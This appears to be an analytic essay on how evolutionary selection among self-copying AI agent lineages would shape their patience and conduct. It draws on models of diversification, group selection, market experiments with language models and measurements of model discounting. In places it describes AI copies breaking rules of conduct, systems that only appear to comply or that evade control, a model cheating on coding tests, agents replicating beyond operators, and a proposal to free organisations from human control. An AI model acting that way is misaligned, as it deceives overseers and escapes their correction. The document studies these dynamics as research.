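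### When a lineage should diversify

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, studied how a population should respond to risks that its members share. In their model, individuals live for one period and choose between two actions, $a$ and $b$. Everyone who chooses the same action has the same random number of offspring, $x_a$ or $x_b$. Offspring inherit the probability $f$ with which their parent chose $a$, and a large population with that probability grows at the rate

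$$E\left[\ln\left(f x_a + (1-f) x_b\right)\right].$$

Suppose $a$ leads to three offspring 60% of the time and none otherwise, while $b$ leads to three exactly when $a$ leads to none. Always choosing $a$ gives an individual the most offspring on average, 1.8. But a population in which everyone does this dies out in the first generation in which $a$ fails. The fastest-growing type chooses $a$ 60% of the time, although its members average only 1.56 offspring. Psychologists call this probability matching and have long puzzled over why people and animals do it.

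If each individual's risk were independent of the others', always choosing $a$ would be best for the population too. Brennan and Lo calculate that after fifty generations, that population would be about 3,325 times as large as one using the best strategy under shared risk.

Brennan and Lo prove that a lineage grows fastest by diversifying between actions $a$ and $b$ when the averages of $x_a/x_b$ and $x_b/x_a$ are both greater than one. If either average is below one, the lineage grows fastest with a single action.

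Suppose a lineage rents hardware from two providers. Each has a 1% chance a month of a fault that deletes 90% of the copies it hosts, and the faults are independent. Every month, each copy chooses a provider afresh. If all the copies choose the same one, faults reduce the lineage's monthly growth by 2.3 percentage points. Splitting the copies equally lowers that loss to 1.2 points, and spreading them equally over ten such providers lowers it to 0.95. If one of two providers let the lineage multiply by 1% more each month than the other did, the lineage should still keep about a third of its copies with the other. It should abandon the worse provider only when the difference reaches about 8% a month.

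Using several providers doesn't protect a lineage from a flaw in its weights, since every copy has the same weights. The lineage needs copies that differ from one another to guard against such a flaw. Exact copying therefore conflicts with safety, unless the lineage can vary the vulnerable parts of its code without changing the time preference it passes on.

A lineage can also diversify its time preferences. Suppose hasty agents double in number in seasons when compute is plentiful and halve in seasons when it is scarce, while patient agents keep the same numbers in both. The two kinds of season are equally likely. A lineage of only hasty or only patient agents has no long-run growth. If every agent tosses a coin each season to decide whether to be hasty, the lineage multiplies by 1.5 in plentiful seasons and 0.75 in scarce ones. It grows by about 6% a season over the long run and overtakes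 the other two lineages.

This works only if agents inherit the habit of tossing the coin. If impatient agents made only impatient copies, and patient agents only patient ones, they would form two separate lineages, and neither would grow in the long run. An observer who tested a few agents in the mixed lineage would find some impatient and some patient, and might wrongly conclude that selection had not yet settled on a discount rate.

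### Copies that share a judge

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same model to deployed AI agents. All copies in a lineage face the same situation, in which they must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a confidential document that a user has asked for. In each generation the environment rewards one choice. The copies that made that choice multiply, and the others leave no successors.

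If the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations, the fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies complete it and 20% follow the rule. Each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always completed the task. Any other division reduces growth by the same sum that measured how far a trader's beliefs were from the truth, with the shares of copies in place of the beliefs. A lineage that has 90% of its copies complete the task loses about 4% of growth per generation. At 99% it loses about 43%, and at 100% it disappears the first time the environment rewards following the rule.

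The case for diversity weakens as the copies' outcomes become less correlated. If all copies face the same verdict in half of the generations, and separate users judge them independently in the rest, the best share of copies completing the task rises to 88%. If they face the same verdict in only a tenth of generations, it rises to 97%. Milder punishment has a similar effect. If copies that wrongly complete the task keep 10% of their successors, the best share is 89%.

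The argument so far assumes that a wrong choice ends only the copies that made it. Brennan and colleagues also consider cases in which one violation leads a regulator or operator to shut down the whole deployment. Diversity is dangerous in these cases, because any copy that breaks the rule ends the others too. In one of their calculations, a single copy has a 0.986 probability of getting through 139 risky occasions without a violation, but the probability that a hundred copies all do so is only 0.25. Each added copy increases the shared risk, so a lineage might last longer by staying small.

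In such cases, a lineage is safest if its copies never take the forbidden action, provided that the rule is right. But if people in fact reward the action on 5% of occasions, and copies that refuse it on those occasions leave no successors, a lineage that always refuses lasts only twenty occasions on average.

Brennan and colleagues write that it is still an open question whether real language models behave as their theory predicts. Their own experiments use small neural networks. Their paper is also about conduct, so it applies to time preference only by analogy. A developer that kept only the quickest agents in some months and only the most thorough in others would similarly select for a mixture of haste and patience.

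### When nobody knows the risk

So far we have assumed that the chance of a failure is known. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out how the discount rate falls with delay when the risk is constant but unknown, as in the earlier example of thieves. The discount for a delay is the chance that the reward survives it (Said 2018, *Hyperbolic discounting*), so when the risk is unknown, we have to average that chance over the possible levels of risk.

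Sozou assumed that small risks are more likely than large ones, following an exponential distribution with mean $k$. The average chance that the reward survives for a time $t$ is then

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-z/k}\, e^{-zt}\, dz = \frac{1}{1+kt} ,$$

where $z$ stands for the possible values of the risk. The discount rate at delay $t$ is $k/(1+kt)$. If $k$ is 10% a month, the rate starts at 10%, drops to 5% after ten months and reaches 1% after ninety. A reward ninety months away counts for a tenth of an immediate one, compared with about one 8,100th if the risk were known to be 10%. Sozou noted that people in experiments also discount short delays more steeply than long ones.

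An agent that discounts this way need not change its mind later. At the start, it values a reward in month twenty at two thirds of the same reward in month ten. If its reserves are still intact in month ten, its estimate of the risk has fallen to 5% a month, and it still values the month-twenty reward at two thirds of the month-ten one. But a copy that an operator restores from the original backup would start again at 10%.

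An unknown risk, like a known one, raises the discount rate on copies only if it threatens the reward for waiting more than it threatens early copies. If it threatens only the reward, agents that copy themselves at 2.3% a month would discount at 12.3% a month for very short delays and at close to 2.3% for very long ones.

Copies can learn about independent risks much faster than about shared ones. Suppose a thousand copies each keep a reserve for a month and none of them loses it. If the risks are independent, the copies have gained a thousand months of experience, and the estimated risk falls from 10% a month to about 0.1%. If a single event would have destroyed all the reserves at once, they have gained only one month of experience, and the estimate falls only to 9.1%.

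## Whose time preference is selected, and how fast

Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI model run in one data centre. They could spend a tenth of their compute for ninety days on rewriting the software that schedules the machines, and from then on the same machines would do 20% more work. The project costs as much as the data centre produces in nine days, and it pays this back by day 135. Whether selection favours agents that take on such projects depends on what selection acts on, because a copy, a model and a company last for different lengths of time. With invented lifetimes, the project works out as follows:

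| What selection acts on | How long it stays in the data centre | Net gain, in days of output |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy | 1 week | −0.7 |
| A lineage of exact copies | 120 days | −3 |
| A model family that goes through several versions | 180 days | +9 |
| The developer that rents the machines | 2 years | +119 |
| The owner of the machines | 10 years | +703 |

A copy that cared only about its own running time would refuse, but this attitude spreads only if it also leads to more copies. The earlier results apply to a lineage of exact copies that control their own copying, and its discount rate is the growth rate plus the rate at which running agents lose their places. A model family can look further ahead if new versions inherit the old ones' patience. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats such a family as one lineage whose generations are cycles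 of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year.

If selection acts on developers, the patience of the surviving companies spreads. Companies survive by paying their bills, and they may train their models to show whatever level of patience sells. If selection acts on owners of compute, the market favours those who reinvest the most, and the owners' pure time preference falls towards zero, although the agents running on their machines could remain just as impatient.

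### Selection inside groups and between them

These units sit inside one another, so selection can push patience in two directions at once. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to firms that use both people and AI agents. If $\pi$ measures a trait and $w$ is the number of successors, then

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar\pi = \operatorname{Cov}_g(w^g,\pi^g) + \operatorname{E}_g\left[\operatorname{Cov}_i(w^g_i,\pi^g_i)\right],$$

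where $\Delta\bar\pi$ is the change in the average trait. The first term compares groups with one another. The second compares members of the same group and averages the result over all groups.

For example, two groups of 100 agents might each share a stock of compute. Hasty agents use the compute to copy themselves, while patient ones leave some of it invested, which benefits everyone in their group. In the group with 80 patient agents, each patient agent leaves 1.4 successors and each hasty one leaves 1.6. In the group with 20 patient agents, compute is scarcer, and the numbers are 0.8 and 1.0.

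The share of patient agents falls in both groups, from 80% to 78% in one and from 20% to 17% in the other. Yet their share of all agents rises from 50% to 53%, because the mostly patient group grows by 44% while the other shrinks by 4%. In the equation, the between-group term is +0.072 and the within-group term is −0.032.

This gain is temporary. Hasty agents outcompete patient ones within each group, so if the groups stay separate, both end up almost entirely hasty. Patience can last only if something keeps creating groups that differ from one another. A company does this when it starts all the copies in each deployment from the same weights and prompt. Those copies begin equally patient, so selection can act only on differences between deployments. Selection within a deployment resumes once its copies start to differ, for instance because they keep different memories and pass them on.

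Harré adds terms through which the success of a firm's employees and the performance of its AI agents affect each other. An employee who is promoted because an AI agent delivered quick results may well set up more agents like it, which would spread the agent's impatience.

Selection also depends on whether copies act separately or together. Lo and Zhao show that if all the instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation, the lineage can't hedge by mixing actions, and selection favours whichever single action gives the higher average logarithm of growth. In the earlier example of plentiful and scarce seasons, a lineage whose agents each tossed a coin to choose whether to be hasty grew by about 6% a season. If one toss decided for all of them, the lineage would not grow at all in the long run. Copies that a central controller runs as one system may therefore lose the benefit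 of diversity that separate agents would have.

### When people decide which models run

Boudry calls it domestication when developers and customers decide which models run. Selection then rewards a model only for results that arrive before these people evaluate it.

A company might compare two coding agents after two weeks and keep the one that completed more tasks. One agent makes quick fixes and completes 110 tasks in the first two weeks and 105 in every two weeks after that. The other tidies the code as it goes. It completes 100 tasks in the first two weeks, then 130 in every two weeks after that because the code is easier to change. The company keeps the quick agent, although after four weeks the other agent would have been ahead by 230 tasks to 215. The test gives no weight to results after its last day, whereas an agent with a steady discount rate gives later results less weight but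 never zero.

The surviving models might still care about the distant future. An agent that cared about its lineage's share a century from now, and knew about the test, would also make quick fixes for two weeks, so its results would look the same as those of an agent that cared only about those two weeks. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem when people restrict AI systems that they judge to be self-serving. If the judgements are unreliable, heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply or that find ways to evade control.

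Developers may also be able to set a model's patience directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models and found that all were risk-averse to some degree. They then fine-tuned an open model on chosen examples until its choices closely matched risk tolerances they had set in advance. Their work concerns risk, but if the same method works for time preference, a developer could change the patience of a whole model family in a single training cycle.

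An owner may want an agent whose patience differs from its own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes the discount factor that a prompt tells a bargaining agent to apply between offers from the owner's discounting over real time. The two can come apart because AI agents exchange offers in seconds, while human review and approval take much longer. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the side that makes the first offer keeps a share of

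$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2},$$

where $\delta_1$ is its own discount factor per round and $\delta_2$ is the other side's. If both are 0.9, it keeps 53%. If it instructs its agent to bargain with a factor of 0.99, and the other side believes this, it keeps 92%. Even impatient owners would then prefer patient bargaining agents, and such agents would spread for a reason unrelated to population growth or saving.

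### An evolving market of language models

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed that payment rules can change the behaviour of a population of language models, even when no agent knows the rules. Each run had twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to work out the same sum with five-digit numbers.

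Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite the survivor's prompt with some variation.

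Rewriting alone might push prompts in some direction, so they also ran a neutral version. It had no payments, and each round they replaced two randomly chosen agents with variants of other randomly chosen ones. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
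| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The changes in the neutral version were not statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues compared final rounds with that version and could attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The fourth, the rise in token use under fines, may have come from the rewriting. When tokens cost money, prompts evolved toward instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder.

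Selection worked quickly here because failing agents soon went bankrupt. At the starting accuracy of 37%, an agent facing fines lost about 215 units a round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. It needed to be right more than 80% of the time to avoid losing money. A typical starting agent in the market that charged for tokens also lasted about five rounds.

The experiment shows selection acting on inherited dispositions in current language models, but it did not measure time preference. Pilgrim and colleagues recorded only accuracy and token use, and no agent chose between a payment now and a larger one later. If agents had been able to invest, the rules would probably have selected against patience, because parents came from the agents with the highest average profit so far. An agent that spent its first ten rounds on an investment that paid off in the eleventh would have been unlikely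 to become a parent before then, and it might have gone bankrupt first.

They also found, more surprisingly, that accuracy collapsed when only tokens cost money. Nobody penalised accuracy, but the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Patience could change in the same way. If agents that plan far ahead also use more compute on each task, customers who choose the cheapest agent might select against long-term planning without intending to.

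### How patient current models are

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven recent models the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Psychologists use it to estimate a number $k$, on the assumption that a reward $D$ days away counts for $1/(1+kD)$ of its size. Sozou derived the same curve for an unknown risk. Someone who takes 11 dollars today over 30 in a week is very impatient, with a $k$ of at least 0.25. Someone who takes 54 dollars today over 55 in 117 days might have a $k$ as low as 0.00016.

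Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used the same questionnaire and compared the models' answers with earlier results for people:

| Who answered | $k$ per day | Days until a reward counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 0.0025 | 400 |
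| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 |

By this measure the models are several times as patient as people, but they are far from extremely patient. Claude values a sum it would receive in a year at only 63% of the same sum today. The questionnaire measures discounting of money, so we can't tell from it how much of this discounting is pure time preference. If Claude applied the same curve to copies, it would give up one copy today for 1.05 copies in thirty days, but in a population that doubled every thirty days, it should require two.

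The figures also change with the method. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum to find the amount at which each Qwen model switched its choice, the smaller model's median $k$ rose to 0.018, above the human figure. When asked to reason before answering, the smaller model chose 31 dollars today over 620 in a week, and its stated reason was that it could use the money immediately. The larger model switched its choice on only 8 of the 27 questions, so its choices barely depended on the sums.

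Ozer and Nti found that models became 2.8 times as impatient when a prompt told them they were under pressure, and 12.6 times as impatient when the same sentence came after an earlier set of answers in the same conversation. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were responding to cues in the conversation and that the questionnaire had not measured a stable trait. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not even choose the later reward more consistently as it grew or as the wait became shorter.

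More capable models do better on some tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The question stated a deadline between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose the smaller sum in at least 95% of cases. The small Qwen model that the researchers studied most closely usually picked whichever option came first in the question.

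An impatient answer may also come from poor planning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that consider later consequences but give them less weight from agents that never consider them. Both might copy themselves too soon, but better planning would correct this only in the second kind of agent.

Some tests leave it unclear whose patience they measure. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later on behalf of a user, so an answer may reflect a model's view of what people want. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told twelve older models to play various roles. Only two reliably became more patient when told to be future-oriented, and these two also chose patiently when told to act as an AI.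 They might simply have picked up the idea that machines are patient from human writing.

Answers to questionnaires may also be a poor guide to what agents do. Ozer and Nti asked models whether they would take improper shortcuts at work, and GPT-5.6 never said it would. When they gave it coding tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions, it cheated in 86% of cases.

These results suggest that an agent's time preference depends on its prompt as well as its weights. An exact copy of the weights would then inherit its parent's patience only if it also got the same prompt and worked in similar circumstances. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents passed on only their prompts, and that was enough for selection to work.

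The measured preferences come from training and prompting, so they show where selection would start. They don't test either prediction, because both concern agents that have long competed by copying themselves. Published evaluations have found that AI models can carry out many steps of autonomous replication in test environments, but sustaining a population of copies against rivals and operators is much harder.

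### Do institutions become patient?

Institutions have competed for much longer than AI agents, and many outlive the people who run them. Hanson, repeating the factor-of-two argument in a post on Overcoming Bias, asked why competition had not already filled the world with patient institutions. Nations, religions, firms and families have all competed to make the future resemble them. Yet financial returns have long stayed well above economic growth, and few institutions have taken advantage of the gap.

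If investments returned 5% a year while the economy grew by 3%, a fund that reinvested everything would grow about sevenfold relative to the economy each century. A fund that started at a millionth of the economy's size would match it in about 720 years, if returns stayed that high. People can't do this because they die and can't control those who inherit their money, but Hanson thinks these problems should matter much less to larger cultural units.

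Hanson offered three explanations. One is that genes still control culture, so the factor-of-two discount applies to institutions too. He thinks this discount approximates actual financial returns fairly well. Another is that people are so bad at long-term planning that cultures learned not to trust their plans and not to leave large reserves where people could steal or waste them. On this account, cultures instead invested in conversion, fertility, prestige and war, because the gains from these are harder to mismanage or steal.

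He prefers the explanation that cultures learn slowly. They have found ways to pursue a few long-term goals, such as converting people to a religion, but no reliable general way to make long-term plans. He mentions that projects costing over a billion dollars absorb 8% of world production and usually take longer, cost more and deliver less than planned.

These explanations have different implications for AI agents. If genes are the reason, agents that copy themselves exactly should not have the problem. If the reason is theft and mismanagement, the problem may return whenever agents manage wealth for one another or for people. Under the explanation Hanson prefers, software institutions would still have to discover how to plan for a century, and they would wait as long as human institutions for feedback on century-long plans.

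In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicted that competition will favour units that care about the distant future and can plan for it. If competition lasts long enough, these units should come to dominate. He would like this to happen sooner, because he thinks neglect of the long run is the world's biggest problem. He expects it to require little coordination, since each nation or firm would gain from learning to plan further ahead.

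He treats caring and planning as separate obstacles. People who make fifty-year plans can have comfortable careers before anyone learns that the plans have failed, so he suggests experimenting with prediction markets, where forecasters bet on outcomes, to make planners more accountable. Longer lives might not help much, because even immortal people could put the short run first.

Even with good plans, impatient people would control most organisations. In his em scenario, Hanson suggests leaving long-term choices to slower ems, which would naturally take longer views. An em that discounts at 3% per subjective year discounts at only 0.3% per calendar year if it runs at a tenth of human speed.

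However, such an em would be far too patient for an economy that doubles every month, unless it allowed for that growth. It would also react slowly, because while an em at human speed thought about a problem for a day, its faster colleagues would live through almost three years.

Hanson's other suggestion is to free some organisations from close human control and let selection favour those that plan well for the long run. He admits he is hesitant to create powerful entities with preferences unlike people's. But he fears that if ordinary people discount the future, refusing to create such entities means neglecting the future permanently.

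### How long selection takes

Hanson says only that long views will win eventually. Lo and Zhao give a lower limit on how long "eventually" must be. Suppose the favoured lineage starts at a fraction $z_0$ of its rival's size, and its growth rate is higher by $\Delta$ per generation. The expected number of generations $\tau$ until it catches up satisfies

$$E[\tau] \ge \frac{\ln(1/z_0)}{\Delta} .$$

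The logarithm of its relative size has to rise by $\ln(1/z_0)$ and gains $\Delta$ per generation on average. The actual time is usually somewhat longer, because shocks make relative size jump, and the lineage tends to land above its rival's size when it overtakes. The two savers with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 followed the same formula without the shocks. Some other cases are:

| Growth advantage per generation | From one hundredth of the rival's size | From one millionth |
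|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 generations | 138 generations |
| 1% | 461 | 1,382 |
| 0.1% | 4,605 | 13,816 |

Starting out very rare slows a variant's spread only moderately. Reducing its initial share from one hundredth to one millionth triples the time it needs, whereas cutting its advantage to a tenth multiplies that time by ten. The length of a generation matters just as much. At one copying cycle a week, 461 generations take about nine years, but at one training cycle every six months they take 230 years.

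Small errors in time preference may slow a lineage's growth very little. In the earlier example of agents that divide compute between two chances to copy, the lineage with the best discount rate doubled in size every 180 weeks relative to one that ignored population growth. Starting from one hundredth of that rival's size, it would need about 23 years to catch up. Against a rival whose discount rate was half as far from the best one, it would need about 92 years. Halving the error cuts the lost growth to about a quarter, so selection becomes weak well before a population reaches the predicted discount rate. Even if the models are right, a forecast for the first few decades should therefore be a range.

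Lo and Zhao also simulated how quickly selection changes a population after people stop restricting which AI systems may replicate. They modeled selection on the probability that an instance uses part of its resources to serve people, not on time preference. An instance that doesn't serve people puts all its resources into its own replication. Serving people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but brings it more human help after a failure that affects all its instances.

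In three cases, selection eventually favoured serving people with probabilities of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The populations started much higher because people had previously penalised the alternative. After fifty AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation, the average probability was still at least 0.87. The median time to come within 0.05 of the final value was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, which is roughly 300 to 1,300 years. If agents completed a generation every week, this would take about 12 to 42 years.

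These numbers don't transfer directly to patience, which might affect growth by more or by less. Lo and Zhao caution that their parameters are hard to estimate, and they leave out selection that works through the organisations that develop and deploy AI. If the growth advantage is small, luck could also keep the worse lineage ahead for hundreds of generations. Over $k$ generations, chance moves the logarithm of the two lineages' relative size by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, while the growth advantage moves it in proportion to $k$.

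Selection can quickly remove a disposition that slows growth. In another of Lo and Zhao's calculations, a lineage gives up 5% of its growth in each normal generation, and after fifty generations its size relative to its rivals has fallen to about 8% of its starting value. If a developer trained agents to be so patient that they lost this much growth, then stopped controlling how they copied themselves, most of that patience would disappear from the population within fifty generations, as long as a less patient lineage was there to replace them.

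The best discount rate may also change before selection reaches it. If the supply of compute grew quickly for ten years and then levelled off, selection in the 23-year case above would be less than halfway complete when the boom ended. A developer that retrained its models every six months could change their patience twenty times in those ten years. So for the first few decades, the developer's choices would probably matter more than the slow differences in growth between lineages.
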